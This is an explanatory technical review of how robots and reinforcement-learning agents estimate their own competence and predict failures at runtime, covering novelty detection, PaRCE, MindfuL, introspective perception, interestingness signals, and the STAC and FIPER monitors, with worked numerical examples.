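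error at step t = (1/n) Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|, for i from 1 to n

Developers usually discard the world model after training, but *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) proposed keeping it running and tested this in simulation and on real equipment.

The method for self-adapting robots assumes that where the world model predicts badly, the policy is also uncertain, since both learned from the same data. That may often be true, but a world model could fail to predict the pictures on a flashing billboard that the car drives past without trouble.

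### Familiar failures and unfamiliar successes

Mittag and colleagues count every step after a fault begins as one that the detector should flag, even if the lander still lands safely, which is what the people who rely on it care about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot makes 900 runs in familiar conditions and 100 in unfamiliar ones. It fails in 27 (3%) of the familiar runs and 30 (30%) of the unfamiliar runs.

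| | Succeeds | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 873 | 27 | 900 |
| Unfamiliar | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 943 | 57 | 1,000 |

A perfect novelty detector stops all 100 unfamiliar runs and no others. This prevents 30 of the 57 failures but also stops 70 runs that would have succeeded. Its AUC is 1 for telling unfamiliar runs from familiar ones, but only 0.73 for telling failures from successes. Better novelty detection cannot raise the 0.73, because the detector is already perfect at detecting novelty.

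The detector is more useful the more often runs fail under unfamiliar conditions. If 90% of the unfamiliar runs failed, it would prevent 90 of 117 failures and stop 10 good runs. If only 3% failed, as under familiar conditions, it would prevent 3 of 30 failures and stop 97 good runs.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this argument on image classifiers. They call an input *out of model scope* if the network misclassifies it. Unlike being out of distribution, which depends on the training data, this also depends on the network, since a better one may classify the same image correctly. Using two networks, they paired each of three image collections with nine unfamiliar sets, including new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect novelty detector.

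Even on new classes, where every answer must be wrong, this detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most of the tests. The missed errors were all on familiar images. On altered images and deliberate attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. For example, one network classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened them by a factor of two. If a test contained 1,000 of each, and bright images counted as unfamiliar, a perfect detector would catch 196 errors, miss 63 and reject 804 correct answers. It is also unclear whether the bright images should count as unfamiliar, since most people would recognise them easily.

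When Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors, the ranking by novelty detection differed from the ranking by error detection. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) similarly reports that methods tuned for novelty are generally worse at detecting failures. A developer who chose a detector by its novelty score could therefore pick one that is worse at catching errors. The same detectors can look for errors without modification, and Guérin and colleagues recommend testing them on that task. They also recommend fitting the detectors only on training images that the network gets right. For one simple detector, this change in fitting raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

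Li and colleagues raise a different objection, that detectors built from a classifier cannot become good at detecting novelty because the classifier learned only what separates its known classes. To find the limit, they trained a second classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector never has both to train on. Even with the largest network they tested, this classifier's AUC was more than five percentage points short of perfect on a difficult set, and ordinary detectors did worse. One common remedy is to train the network to be uncertain about a collection of extra, unfamiliar images. This improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.

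Some of the poor results in this field come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark that had put one of the classes used in training among the unfamiliar images. Correcting the mistake raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911, although a gap remained between ordinary detectors and one with access to unfamiliar data. A better classifier also doesn't always make a better detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) covers 21 detection methods and 56 versions of one network, and finds that average detection performance first improved as the network's accuracy rose, then got worse.

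### What novelty detection is good for

Novelty detectors do not need examples of failure, which makes them useful for a new robot that has rarely failed, or one whose failures are too dangerous to collect. They can also warn when other estimates rest on data that is no longer relevant, for example when a car whose performance forecast is based on dry roads reaches an icy one. The warning means that the forecast no longer applies, but it does not predict that the car will fail.

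Bomatter and Gouk measured how much such a warning helps. Their classifier, trained on brain recordings with 100 measurements per second, labeled recordings as normal or abnormal. They made unfamiliar versions with 200 measurements per second, a mismatch that also occurs by accident in practice. The novelty detector used the noise test described above, with a threshold that should reject 1% of familiar recordings. A separate check rejected answers when the classifier's corrected confidence was below 60%.

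| Method | Accuracy, familiar only | Accuracy, mixed data | Share of mixed data answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 80.5% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Novelty detector | 80.8% | 80.7% | 49.5% |
| Confidence check | 83.8% | 69.3% | 89.2% |
| Both | 84.1% | 84.1% | 43.7% |

Half of the mixed data was unfamiliar, so the classifier must have been right on only about 54.5% of the unfamiliar recordings, little better than a coin toss. Rejecting them therefore lost few useful answers. The confidence check could not detect unfamiliar recordings, but it was much better at finding errors among familiar ones, where the novelty score was nearly useless. Neither measure is therefore a good substitute for the other.

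How much a novelty score helps depends on how different the unfamiliar inputs are from the training data. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, also accept an answer only if the input is familiar enough and the confidence is high enough. They measure performance with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of familiar inputs that get an accepted, correct answer. For a small classifier with 100 classes, adding the best novelty score raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 when they were similar. These gains are optimistic because they were calculated with the best thresholds for the test data. When the researchers chose thresholds on one unfamiliar set and applied them to another, F1 was 26.0, compared with 31.9 for the best possible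 thresholds.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs may work best where a warning matters most. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, detectors had a higher AUC where the model's error grew more on unfamiliar materials. But in three of the five tasks, even a classifier trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar features did no better than chance.

*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) acknowledges that its planner is biased against states it has not seen. This caution has a drawback, because a robot with such a planner would rarely gather the experience that could show whether it can handle those states.

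### PaRCE, a single score for both problems

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, combine confidence and familiarity into a competence estimate for image classifiers. They define the competence ρ(X) for an image X as the probability that the classifier's answer is right. If D means that the image comes from the training distribution, then

ρ(X) ≥ P(answer is right | X, D) · P(D | X)

The classifier's confidence provides the first factor. The second comes from the reconstruction error ℓ(X) of an autoencoder whose encoder has the same structure as the classifier. On held-out familiar images, Pohland and Tomlin measure the average error μ and the standard deviation σ for each class. The full estimate is

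ρ̂(X) = p_max · Σ p_c · [1 − Φ((ℓ(X) − 2μ_c)/σ_c − z)]

Here p_c is the classifier's probability for class c, p_max is the largest of these, and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. They choose z so that the average estimate on the held-out images matches the classifier's accuracy on them.

For example, suppose every class has μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.01, z is 0, and the classifier is 90% confident on each of two images. For the first image, with a typical error of 0.02, the bracket is about 0.98 and the competence estimate is 0.88. For the second, with an error of 0.05, the bracket is about 0.16 and the estimate is 0.14.

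Pohland and Tomlin compared PaRCE with 11 other methods on three sets of images. The classifiers' training images showed an uninhabited moon, German speed-limit signs of 30 km/h and above, and the woods and lawns of a park. The unfamiliar images showed a moon with evidence of habitation, 20 km/h signs, and the park's pavilion. The table gives AUCs for PaRCE and for plain output confidence.

| Task | Method | Moon | Signs | Park |
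|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers vs unfamiliar images | PaRCE | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| | Confidence | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Correct vs wrong answers on familiar images | PaRCE | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| | Confidence | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

PaRCE was much better than plain confidence at recognising unfamiliar images of the moon and the park, but no better at finding errors on familiar images. On familiar park images, it was only slightly better than guessing at finding errors, while confidence after temperature scaling scored 0.87.

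A more direct test of competence used familiar images with altered brightness, contrast, colour saturation, sharpness or noise. PaRCE separated changes that left accuracy high from those that made it low, with AUCs of 0.83, 0.87 and 0.87 on the three sets. The best AUCs among the other methods were 0.68, 0.81 and 0.70.

The formula still treats unfamiliar as incapable, because it leaves out the chance that the classifier is right about an unfamiliar image. For a speed-limit sign that the classifier has no label for, that chance is zero, so leaving it out causes no error. But in the example of 1,000 runs, 70 of the 100 unfamiliar runs succeeded, and a score built this way would be close to zero for all 100. The choice of z cannot correct this, because that choice relies only on familiar images. A better estimate would need a record of how the system performed when conditions changed.

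## Predicting performance from a memory of past conditions

BAE Systems built a record of this kind for CAML. Its software, MindfuL, runs alongside a learned system and stores the conditions the system has encountered and how well it performed in them. MindfuL looks up current conditions in this record to forecast the system's performance. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) gives two examples of the competence reports the company had in mind. In one, the system has navigated obstacles 1,000 times in sunny, dry surroundings with more than 99% accuracy. In the other, it has done so only 100 times in rain, with 80% accuracy, and MindfuL recommends that a person take over.

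### How MindfuL works

Allen tested MindfuL on a simulated ground robot with a camera. A version of AlexNet, a neural network built in 2012 to classify images, labelled each camera image "blocked" (an obstacle within six metres) or "free". Simulated laser measurements provided the correct labels.

MindfuL first reduces each image to a mixture of *topics*, which takes up far less space than the image. It finds the topics with a hierarchical Dirichlet process, a statistical method that researchers often use to sort documents by subject. Words such as "goal" and "referee" tend to occur in the same articles, so the method can group them into a topic without any information about football. MindfuL treats each image as a document and small visual patterns as its words. An image might be 70% a topic common in dark scenes and 30% a topic common in rain.

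The developers do not have to choose the number of topics. In a simple Dirichlet process, the i-th item joins an existing group k, which has nₖ members, with probability nₖ/(α + i − 1), and starts a new group with probability α/(α + i − 1). If α is 1 and the first nine items form groups of six and three, the tenth has a 60% chance of joining the group of six, a 30% chance of joining the group of three and a 10% chance of starting a new one. These probabilities do not yet account for how well the item fits each group. The process is *hierarchical* because all images draw on one shared list of topics, so any two images can be compared. MindfuL keeps this list fixed after training.

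The topics have numbers instead of names. Topic 9 was strong in scenes with lava on the ground, and the word "volcano" for it came from AlexNet's own labels. To name more topics, the team spent about four and a half hours labelling images with terms such as "dark", "shadow" and "building close". Allen still could not find a meaning for Topic 16, although it helped predict what the network would do. A competence report that mentions Topic 16 would not help an operator much.

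For every training image, MindfuL stores the topics and whether the network was right. It compares the current image's topics P with each stored set Q by their relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) )

The divergence between two mixtures is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. If the current image is 80% dark and 20% rain, its divergence is about 0.03 from a stored image that is 70% dark and 30% rain, and about 1.36 from one that is 10% dark and 90% rain. MindfuL counts the stored images that are similar enough and reports how often the network was right on them. For one image, it found 8,312 similar stored images and labeled the situation "familiar".

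The same count also serves as a novelty detector, which was all the first version of MindfuL offered. When the team simulated a camera that had fallen out of its housing, the number of similar images dropped from about 10,000 to about 200. This drop is clear, but it comes from one drastic fault, and someone still has to decide how few similar images should trigger an alarm.

MindfuL also records the network's strategy, which it derives from *activations*, the numbers that units in one layer pass on to the next. For each image, Allen took the 4,096 activations just before the final answer and used a method called UMAP to reduce them to two numbers while keeping similar patterns close together. A clustering method then sorted the results into 11 groups, each of which counts as a strategy. Allen could interpret nine of them, including the ones for night scenes, for shadows, and for red objects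 and walls.

These groups look more like kinds of image than ways of doing a task. The idea is more convincing in Allen's other experiment, in which a simulated pursuer learned to catch a moving target. Allen used the 351,000 activations from each game to sort the games into 13 groups, including head-on approaches and L-shaped turns. The pursuer won every game in three of the groups. When Allen grouped the games by the pursuer's actions alone, every group contained both wins and losses. However, Allen had chosen 13 groups partly because that number best separated wins from losses, so the choice accounts for some of the separation.

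A network's strategy can add information when it does not match the conditions. Planer and Sierchio give the example of a network that normally uses strategy 1 in the dark. If it uses strategy 8 on a dark road, and strategy 8 has previously occurred only in sunshine, the network is probably processing the image in an unsuitable way.

MindfuL feeds the topics into two more models, one that predicts the strategy and one that predicts whether the network's answer will be right. A method called SHAP then divides each forecast among the topics. For example, suppose the average forecast is 90%, darkness alone would lower it to 80%, rain alone to 85%, and both together to 60%. Darkness takes off 10 points if it is counted first and 25 if it is counted after rain, so its share is the average of the two, 17.5. Rain's share is 12.5, and the two shares add up to the full drop of 30 points.

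The whole assessment took just under two seconds with 10,000 stored images. That is fast enough for an analyst looking through photographs, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about 25 metres in that time.

### What the tests found

MindfuL predicted the right strategy for 64% of about 48,000 images, compared with about 9% expected from random guessing among 11 strategies. Allen could raise the accuracy to about 85% by merging strategies that the model often confused, but this would leave only four strategies, which would be too broad to give an operator much information.

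MindfuL's forecasts of whether the network would be right were correct for 98.8% of the training images, but for only 68% of the test images, which had new obstacles in a different arrangement. Allen compares the 68% with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, but the network was right on 69% of the test images, so always predicting "right" would have scored 69%. MindfuL's forecasts might still separate successes from failures better than a constant prediction would, but showing that would require an AUC.

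A later version of MindfuL did much better on its developers' measures. Planer and Sierchio used an AlexNet to estimate the distance to obstacles, and the simulated car had to manoeuvre if anything was within eight metres. They generated 80,000 images in the Gazebo simulator, with conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. They also included information about strategy and performance when MindfuL learned its topics, which should favour topics that matter for competence over those that only describe the scenery.

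| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How well the software identifies the conditions that affect competence | Above 95% |
| Correctness | The share of trials in which it predicts the right strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution over strategies |
| Fidelity | How often performance falls within the predicted range, scored with the Brier score | 80% with a few broad combinations of conditions, 99% with detailed ones |
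| Reliability | How often the network meets the operator's requirements | No figure |

A reliability requirement might be, for example, that the network must detect 99% of obstacles in sunshine in time to avoid them. This measure is the closest to what an operator wants to know, and the only one without a result.

The fidelity figures are hard to interpret without the network's success rate, which Planer and Sierchio do not give. They treat higher fidelity as better, so fidelity may be one minus the Brier score. In that case, a constant estimate of 0.5 would score 75%, and 80% would be a weak result. A fidelity of 99% would be excellent for a network that succeeds half the time, but unremarkable for one that succeeds 99% of the time.

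Planer and Sierchio also write that they measured the network's competence on the training images, but they do not say which images the scores in the table come from. If these were training images too, the scores could fall as sharply on new images as Allen's did. The improvement from broad to detailed conditions would be especially doubtful, because a model with many detailed conditions can more easily memorise its training data.

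Even with separate test images, results from one simulator could not show whether the method works outdoors. The team chose the weather and lighting, so high coverage means that MindfuL recovered those conditions, not that it would discover one they had left out, such as mud on the lens. Simulated rain may also affect a network differently from real rain. If many of the 80,000 images are neighbouring frames from the same drives, as in Allen's tests, they amount to far fewer independent cases.

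### From correlates to causes

The conditions that MindfuL links to good or bad performance may not cause it. Suppose nearly all of a car's night drives were in rain, and only the wet road made it fail. Its memory would also link failure to darkness, so MindfuL would underestimate the car's competence on a dry night. Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA* describes software that instead learns probabilistic causal models of how surroundings such as weather and terrain affect a robot's competence.

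Finding causes usually takes experiments. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) recommends listing rival explanations of an agent's behaviour, then changing the agent's situation in ways that make the explanations predict different results. In one example, an analyst has to find out which of two agents leads and which mimics it. For the car, developers could simulate dry nights and rainy days. This is easy in a simulator but slow on real roads, because developers can't control the weather.

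Charles River Analytics gives no measured results for ALPACA's causal models, so it is unclear whether they forecast competence better than correlations do. Its partners at UT Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst report measurements of a different method in papers that acknowledge the same DARPA contract.

### Robots that learn where their vision fails

In *introspective perception*, a second model learns to predict a vision system's errors from the raw images. *Introspective Perception* (2016) introduced the idea and argued that such a model predicts errors better than a classifier's own uncertainty does. Early versions needed people to supply examples of failures. Rabiee and Biswas (2019), in *IVOA*, automated this with a second sensor that is available only some of the time. Where the camera and the second sensor lead to different plans for avoiding obstacles, the robot marks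 that part of the image as unreliable. A model then learns what unreliable patches look like, so it can recognise them without the second sensor.

*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) adds a way for a robot to find errors by comparing images over time. The robot tracks its position by following visual landmarks, such as the corner of a window, from one image to the next. After working out how far it moved, it calculates where the corner should appear in the new image. The error is the distance between this point and the one the tracking software picked. During training, the robot checks its calculated movement against a laser scanner, so that a wrong position does not produce wrong labels.

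A neural network learns to predict these errors for every part of an image, and the tracking software gives less weight to landmarks in unreliable parts. The network learned to predict larger errors for reflections, glare, pedestrians and the robot's own shadow, although nobody had listed these as sources of error. On a university campus, the mean distance between tracking failures rose from 357 metres without introspection to 621 metres with it. The robot covered just over 7 km, including the training drives, so these averages are based on at most about 20 and 11 failures. In a simulated city, the mean distance rose from 313 to 450 metres.

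The benefit depends on how difficult the images are. On KITTI, a standard set of recordings from a car, the ordinary software had no tracking failures, and introspection left the average position error unchanged at 0.77%. In two of the simulated drives, introspection made tracking failures more frequent. In both, the car was turning fast, few landmarks stayed in view, and the software had rejected some that it needed.

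Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021), in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, use predicted vision errors to choose a route. Their robot has a map of places and connections, and each connection has an expected travel time and a probability of failure. One network picks out image patches where the robot is likely to misjudge distance. Two others estimate whether those patches will lead to a failure such as a collision, because a misjudged distance to a far wall may do no harm. After each trip along a connection, the robot updates the log odds l of failure there:

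lₜ = log( pₜ/(1 − pₜ) ) + lₜ₋₁ − l₀

Here pₜ is the probability of failure estimated from the latest images, and l₀ is the initial log odds of failure. If the initial estimate is 5% and the images give 50%, the estimate rises to 50%. A second trip with the same result raises it to 95%. The formula treats the trips as independent evidence, so if the networks misjudge the same shiny floor twice, the estimate becomes more certain without becoming more accurate. The planner then looks for the route with the lowest expected cost, including recovery from failures.

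Rabiee and colleagues compared this with a planner that counts past failures on each connection. Both start in a building they have never seen, but the counting planner has to fail at a spot before it can avoid that spot.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with introspective perception | Completed by counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot in a maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot on a whole floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |
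| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% |

The differences on the real robot were only three and four tasks, but the simulation showed differences in the same direction. Rabiee and colleagues also trained a network to predict failures directly from whole images, without the intermediate step. It did about as well as their method in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one. Robots rarely fail badly, so there are few examples to learn from, whereas vision errors are common and look similar in many places.

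### What a memory leaves out

The networks in the route planner correctly predicted more than 70% of failures in a simulated city that was not used in training. Most of the mistakes involved causes of failure that looked very different from the training examples. A model of vision errors can therefore have the same trouble with unfamiliar images as the vision system it checks. Rabiee and Biswas argue that the checking model has an easier task. If an image is too dark for judging distance, for example, the model only has to recognise the darkness. This holds for poor images, but a clear image of an unfamiliar obstacle could mislead both.

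Their own tests of a learned distance estimator partly support this concern. On familiar streets, the checking model's F1 score for finding errors of more than a metre was 0.69, compared with 0.72 for an ensemble of three estimators. In a new neighbourhood, the checking model's score fell to 0.65, while the ensemble's stayed at 0.72. The checking model had the better log loss in both places. It also took 17 milliseconds per image, compared with the ensemble's 245, which matters on a robot with a small computer.

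A memory also fails when it omits the condition that matters. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) examines robots that use human feedback to learn when they can act alone. Suppose a person lets a delivery robot cross quiet streets but stops it at busy ones, and the robot records only that it was at a crossing. The feedback then looks inconsistent, and the robot asks for help more often than it needs to. The paper's method identifies the missing feature and adds it to the robot's model, which raised competence and lowered operating costs. But the robot can only add a feature it can observe.

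*Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) handles places missing from the robot's memory by comparing meanings as well as images. For example, if the memory contains the statement that the robot is not competent in nature, the method lowers its competence estimate in a park because a park resembles nature. This lets developers enter what they know before the first run. However, places with similar meanings may not be equally difficult for the robot, and a park with paved paths may be no harder than a street.

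Performance in rare combinations of conditions is hard to predict even if the memory records every condition separately, because a handful of runs on rainy nights would leave a very wide confidence interval for performance. MindfuL can represent a rainy night as a mixture of topics and forecast from runs in rain and runs in darkness. But headlights reflected on a wet road may cause trouble that neither rain nor darkness causes alone, and that trouble would not appear in the separate records.

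*MAGELLAN* (2025) addresses this problem on a larger scale. It predicts how fast a language-model agent will improve at different goals, to help the agent choose what to practise. Its experiments track competence estimates with 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 possible goals. With so many goals, few can have a long record of their own, so the estimate for one goal has to draw on results from others. A wrong estimate here wastes practice time, instead of sending a robot into danger as it could in MindfuL.

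The hardest failures to predict are those whose cause no sensor detects. If a robot's depth camera and ordinary camera both miss a glass door, their readings match, and the robot labels the patch as reliable. Worn brakes do not show in camera images either, so the memory would give a car with worn brakes the same estimate as one with good brakes. Allen proposes combining several kinds of sensor in one set of topics, which would help with the brakes only if one of the sensors responds to brake wear.

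## Warning signals inside the running policy

A memory of past conditions may not reveal that a car's brakes are worn. But when the car brakes, it slows down less than usual, and this may change the numbers its policy computes at every step, such as the probability of each action. Researchers have tried to use these numbers as warnings in agents trained by reinforcement learning and in robots that learned from human demonstrations.

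### Five signals from a reinforcement learning agent

Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe five such signals, developed at SRI International under a DARPA contract. They call them dimensions of *interestingness*, because an unusual value may give a person reason to look more closely at the agent. The agent's policy network gives each action a probability, and its value network estimates V(s), the sum of future rewards the agent can expect from state s. All five signals come from these outputs and the rewards, are scaled from −1 to 1, and need only data up to the present step.

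*Value* is V(s), rescaled so that the lowest estimate in all recorded runs becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. *Goal conduciveness* measures how fast the value is changing. If v is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then

goal conduciveness = sin(arctan(100 · dv/dt))

A rise of 0.01 per step gives about 0.71, and a fall of 0.01 gives −0.71.

*Incongruity* is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the value network predicted and what followed:

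incongruity at step t = rₜ + γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

Suppose the estimate is 40 when the car with worn brakes starts to slow down. The next step brings no reward and leaves the car closer to the obstacle than usual, so the estimate falls to 30. With γ = 0.99, the error is −10.3, meaning the step went worse than predicted. The researchers then divide the error by the range of rewards in the task. The signal works here only if the value network has learned that being so close at that speed is bad.

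*Confidence* depends on how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the n possible actions. The measure of evenness is the normalised entropy J:

J = −(1/log n) Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

confidence = 1 − 2J

If the policy gives four actions the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, J is about 0.12 and confidence is about 0.76. If all four actions are equally probable, J is 1 and confidence is −1. The formula ignores whether the favoured action is right, so a policy that gives 97% to steering into a wall also has a confidence of 0.76. Confidence can also be too low. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and the policy gives each side 50% and the other two actions nothing, confidence is only 0.

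*Riskiness* is meant to show how much depends on choosing the right action. Some agents estimate the value of every action, and for them riskiness is the difference between the best and the worst. The SRI agent has no such estimates, so Sequeira and colleagues used the two highest action probabilities instead:

riskiness = 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1

In the example with 0.97 and 0.01, this version gives 0.92. The researchers acknowledge that it usually resembles confidence. It also leaves out the worst action.

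### What the signals revealed in StarCraft II

Sequeira and colleagues tested the signals on an agent they had trained to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent has to destroy a command centre at the far end of a map. On the way, it can capture guarded buildings that provide reinforcements. A factory provides siege tanks, and a starport provides Banshees, which are aircraft that can fly over obstacles and can't be shot down by the centre's defenders. In 1,000 runs with random starting conditions, the agent destroyed the command centre 36% of the time, lost all its units 25% of the time and ran out of time in the rest.

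The researchers grouped the runs by their signals alone. They compared runs with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses sequences so that similar patterns line up even if one run is slower. The best grouping had eight clusters, but one contained only a single run, so they used the second-best grouping, which had seven. The table shows the average value and confidence in five of these seven clusters.

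| What happened in the cluster | Value | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marines capture the starport, and the aircraft destroy the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Marines attack an unprotected command centre, or die attacking another building | −0.39 | 0.31 |
| Marauders attack the command centre or another building and fail | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Marines capture two buildings and get siege tanks, then wander around | −0.65 | −0.25 |
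| Marauders capture a building and get siege tanks, then wander around | −0.71 | −0.37 |

The clusters were defined by their signals, so they necessarily differed in them. They also differed in what happened on the map, which is more informative. They separated runs that began with Marines from runs that began with Marauders (two kinds of infantry), and they showed that the agent had not learned what to do with siege tanks. A developer could respond by training the agent on more battles with tanks.

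However, confidence was a poor guide to success. It was 0.36 in the cluster where the aircraft destroyed the command centre and 0.31 in a cluster where many of the Marines died. Value separated these two clusters much better. Incongruity was between −0.01 and 0.01 in every cluster, so it is hard to conclude much from its differences.

To find out what drives each signal, the researchers trained models to predict it from 529 features of the battle, such as the health of each force. They then used SHAP, the method MindfuL uses to divide a forecast among conditions, to measure how much each feature contributed. The estimated value depended most on the distance to the command centre, the health of both forces and whether the agent was attacking the centre. In one run, confidence in the use of the aircraft dropped suddenly around step 85. The replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from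 the command centre to help ground units in a fight, and the SHAP values indicated the same change.

Such an attribution explains why the signal changed, which may not be why the agent wins or loses. The models for goal conduciveness and incongruity were too inaccurate to use. The researchers split the data for the other models by time step, so neighbouring steps of one battle could be in both the training and test data. This makes prediction look easier than it would be in a new battle. The study involved no users and did not measure how well any of the signals predicts success.

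*IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) turned the method into a toolkit for more kinds of agent and added two signals. *Stochasticity* estimates aleatoric uncertainty from agents that predict a range of possible returns. *Familiarity* estimates epistemic uncertainty from how closely the models in an ensemble agree about the next state. Sequeira and Gervasio tried the toolkit on the StarCraft agent, on the video game Breakout and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

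The Hopper agent performed very well, but its average confidence was −0.8, compared with about 0 for the StarCraft agent that won 36% of its battles. An operator therefore cannot compare confidence between tasks, though it may still be informative within a task. Hopper's confidence in controlling its foot joint peaked as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect, so a low value there does not indicate a problem.

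In Breakout, the clusters separated early failures from long, successful runs without any information about the score. One cluster contained 70 runs in which the ball got above the wall and destroyed it from there. The researchers chose five clusters for ease of illustration, although their statistical criterion favoured 14. This study did not involve users either, and the toolkit is for experts in reinforcement learning. In an earlier 2020 user study, the same researchers showed people video clips chosen using such signals, and some signals conveyed an agent's abilities better than others.

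### Disagreement between successive plans

Many robots learn by *imitation*, from recordings of people doing the task. Their policies usually have no value network, so a monitor cannot use value, goal conduciveness or incongruity. But most of these policies compute a sequence of future actions, carry out the first few and then compute a new sequence. The unused part of the old sequence overlaps with the new one, so a monitor can compare the two.

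Suppose a policy plans hand positions of 10, 12, 14 and 16 cm for the next four steps. The robot carries out the first two, and the policy then plans a new sequence that begins with 14.2 and 16.1 cm. These differ from the two remaining positions in the old plan by an average of 0.15 cm. If the new sequence had begun with 9 and 7 cm, the average difference would have been 7 cm, which would suggest that the robot is moving erratically.

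A single large mismatch may be harmless, because the policy may have switched from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, therefore compare whole distributions of plans. Their policies turn random noise into actions, so repeated sampling gives different sequences for the same camera image. Their method, STAC, draws many sequences at each planning step and measures the statistical distance D between the overlapping parts of two successive batches. It adds up the distances over the run:

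score at step t = Σ D(old plans, new plans)

The alarm goes off when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. The researchers used 50 such runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real robot.

In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar size. STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 7% of the successful runs, with an average warning time of 14.7 seconds. Three other detectors, which compared camera images with those from earlier successful runs, raised an alarm in every run, whether the policy failed or succeeded, because they detected the unfamiliar boxes, which the policy could often handle.

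STAC was too slow for the real robots in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), where it needed 1.45 seconds per step to draw and compare 256 sequences. Its alarms also usually came after an average successful run would have finished. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. A total over the whole run keeps growing, and failed runs last longer, so a high total may mean only that the robot is taking a long time.

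### Novelty of internal features

Xu and colleagues looked for unfamiliar observations instead. They compared several scores that require data only from successful runs, and the most consistent one works like the noise test for brain recordings. A network trained on familiar observations converts each new one into noise, and the score is the squared length of the result. Computing the score took about 0.04 seconds per step. The threshold changes during a run because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others. Conformal prediction sets how far a score may rise above the average for its stage.

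The researchers tested four simulated tasks, such as placing a square on a peg, and moved the camera by 10 cm midway through some runs. They also had a two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill. They scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. Both figures use the best score in each setting, which a developer would not know in advance.

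False alarms were common when the robot's surroundings changed. When the towel was crumpled or a new colour, most methods did worse, and some raised an alarm in nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new setting worked better, but someone has to collect those runs first.

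Another remedy is to check whether the anomaly matters. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to filter out harmless statistical anomalies. It reports a 17.38% gain in accuracy on the BotFails test.

### Combining the two signals

Römer and colleagues assume that a failure usually involves both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. Their monitor, FIPER, uses two networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its output on observations from successful runs. The second network's copying error tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations than on familiar ones.

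FIPER uses entropy for the actions, because variance can be higher for a safe set of plans than for an unsafe one. Suppose a policy draws ten plans for passing an obstacle, and five pass 9 cm to the left of its centre and five 9 cm to the right. The variance is 81 cm², although every plan avoids the obstacle. If the ten plans were spread evenly from 9 cm left to 9 cm right, the variance would be only 33 cm², although the middle ones would hit it. Entropy ranks the two sets correctly. With bins 2 cm wide, it is 0.69 for the two groups and 2.30 for the even spread.

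FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so one odd image does not set off an alarm. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The table shows average results for different rules and thresholds. Warning time is given as a share of the longest permitted run, and only for failures FIPER caught.

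| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Sensitive | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Strict | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score is high | Sensitive | 100% | 95% | 2% |

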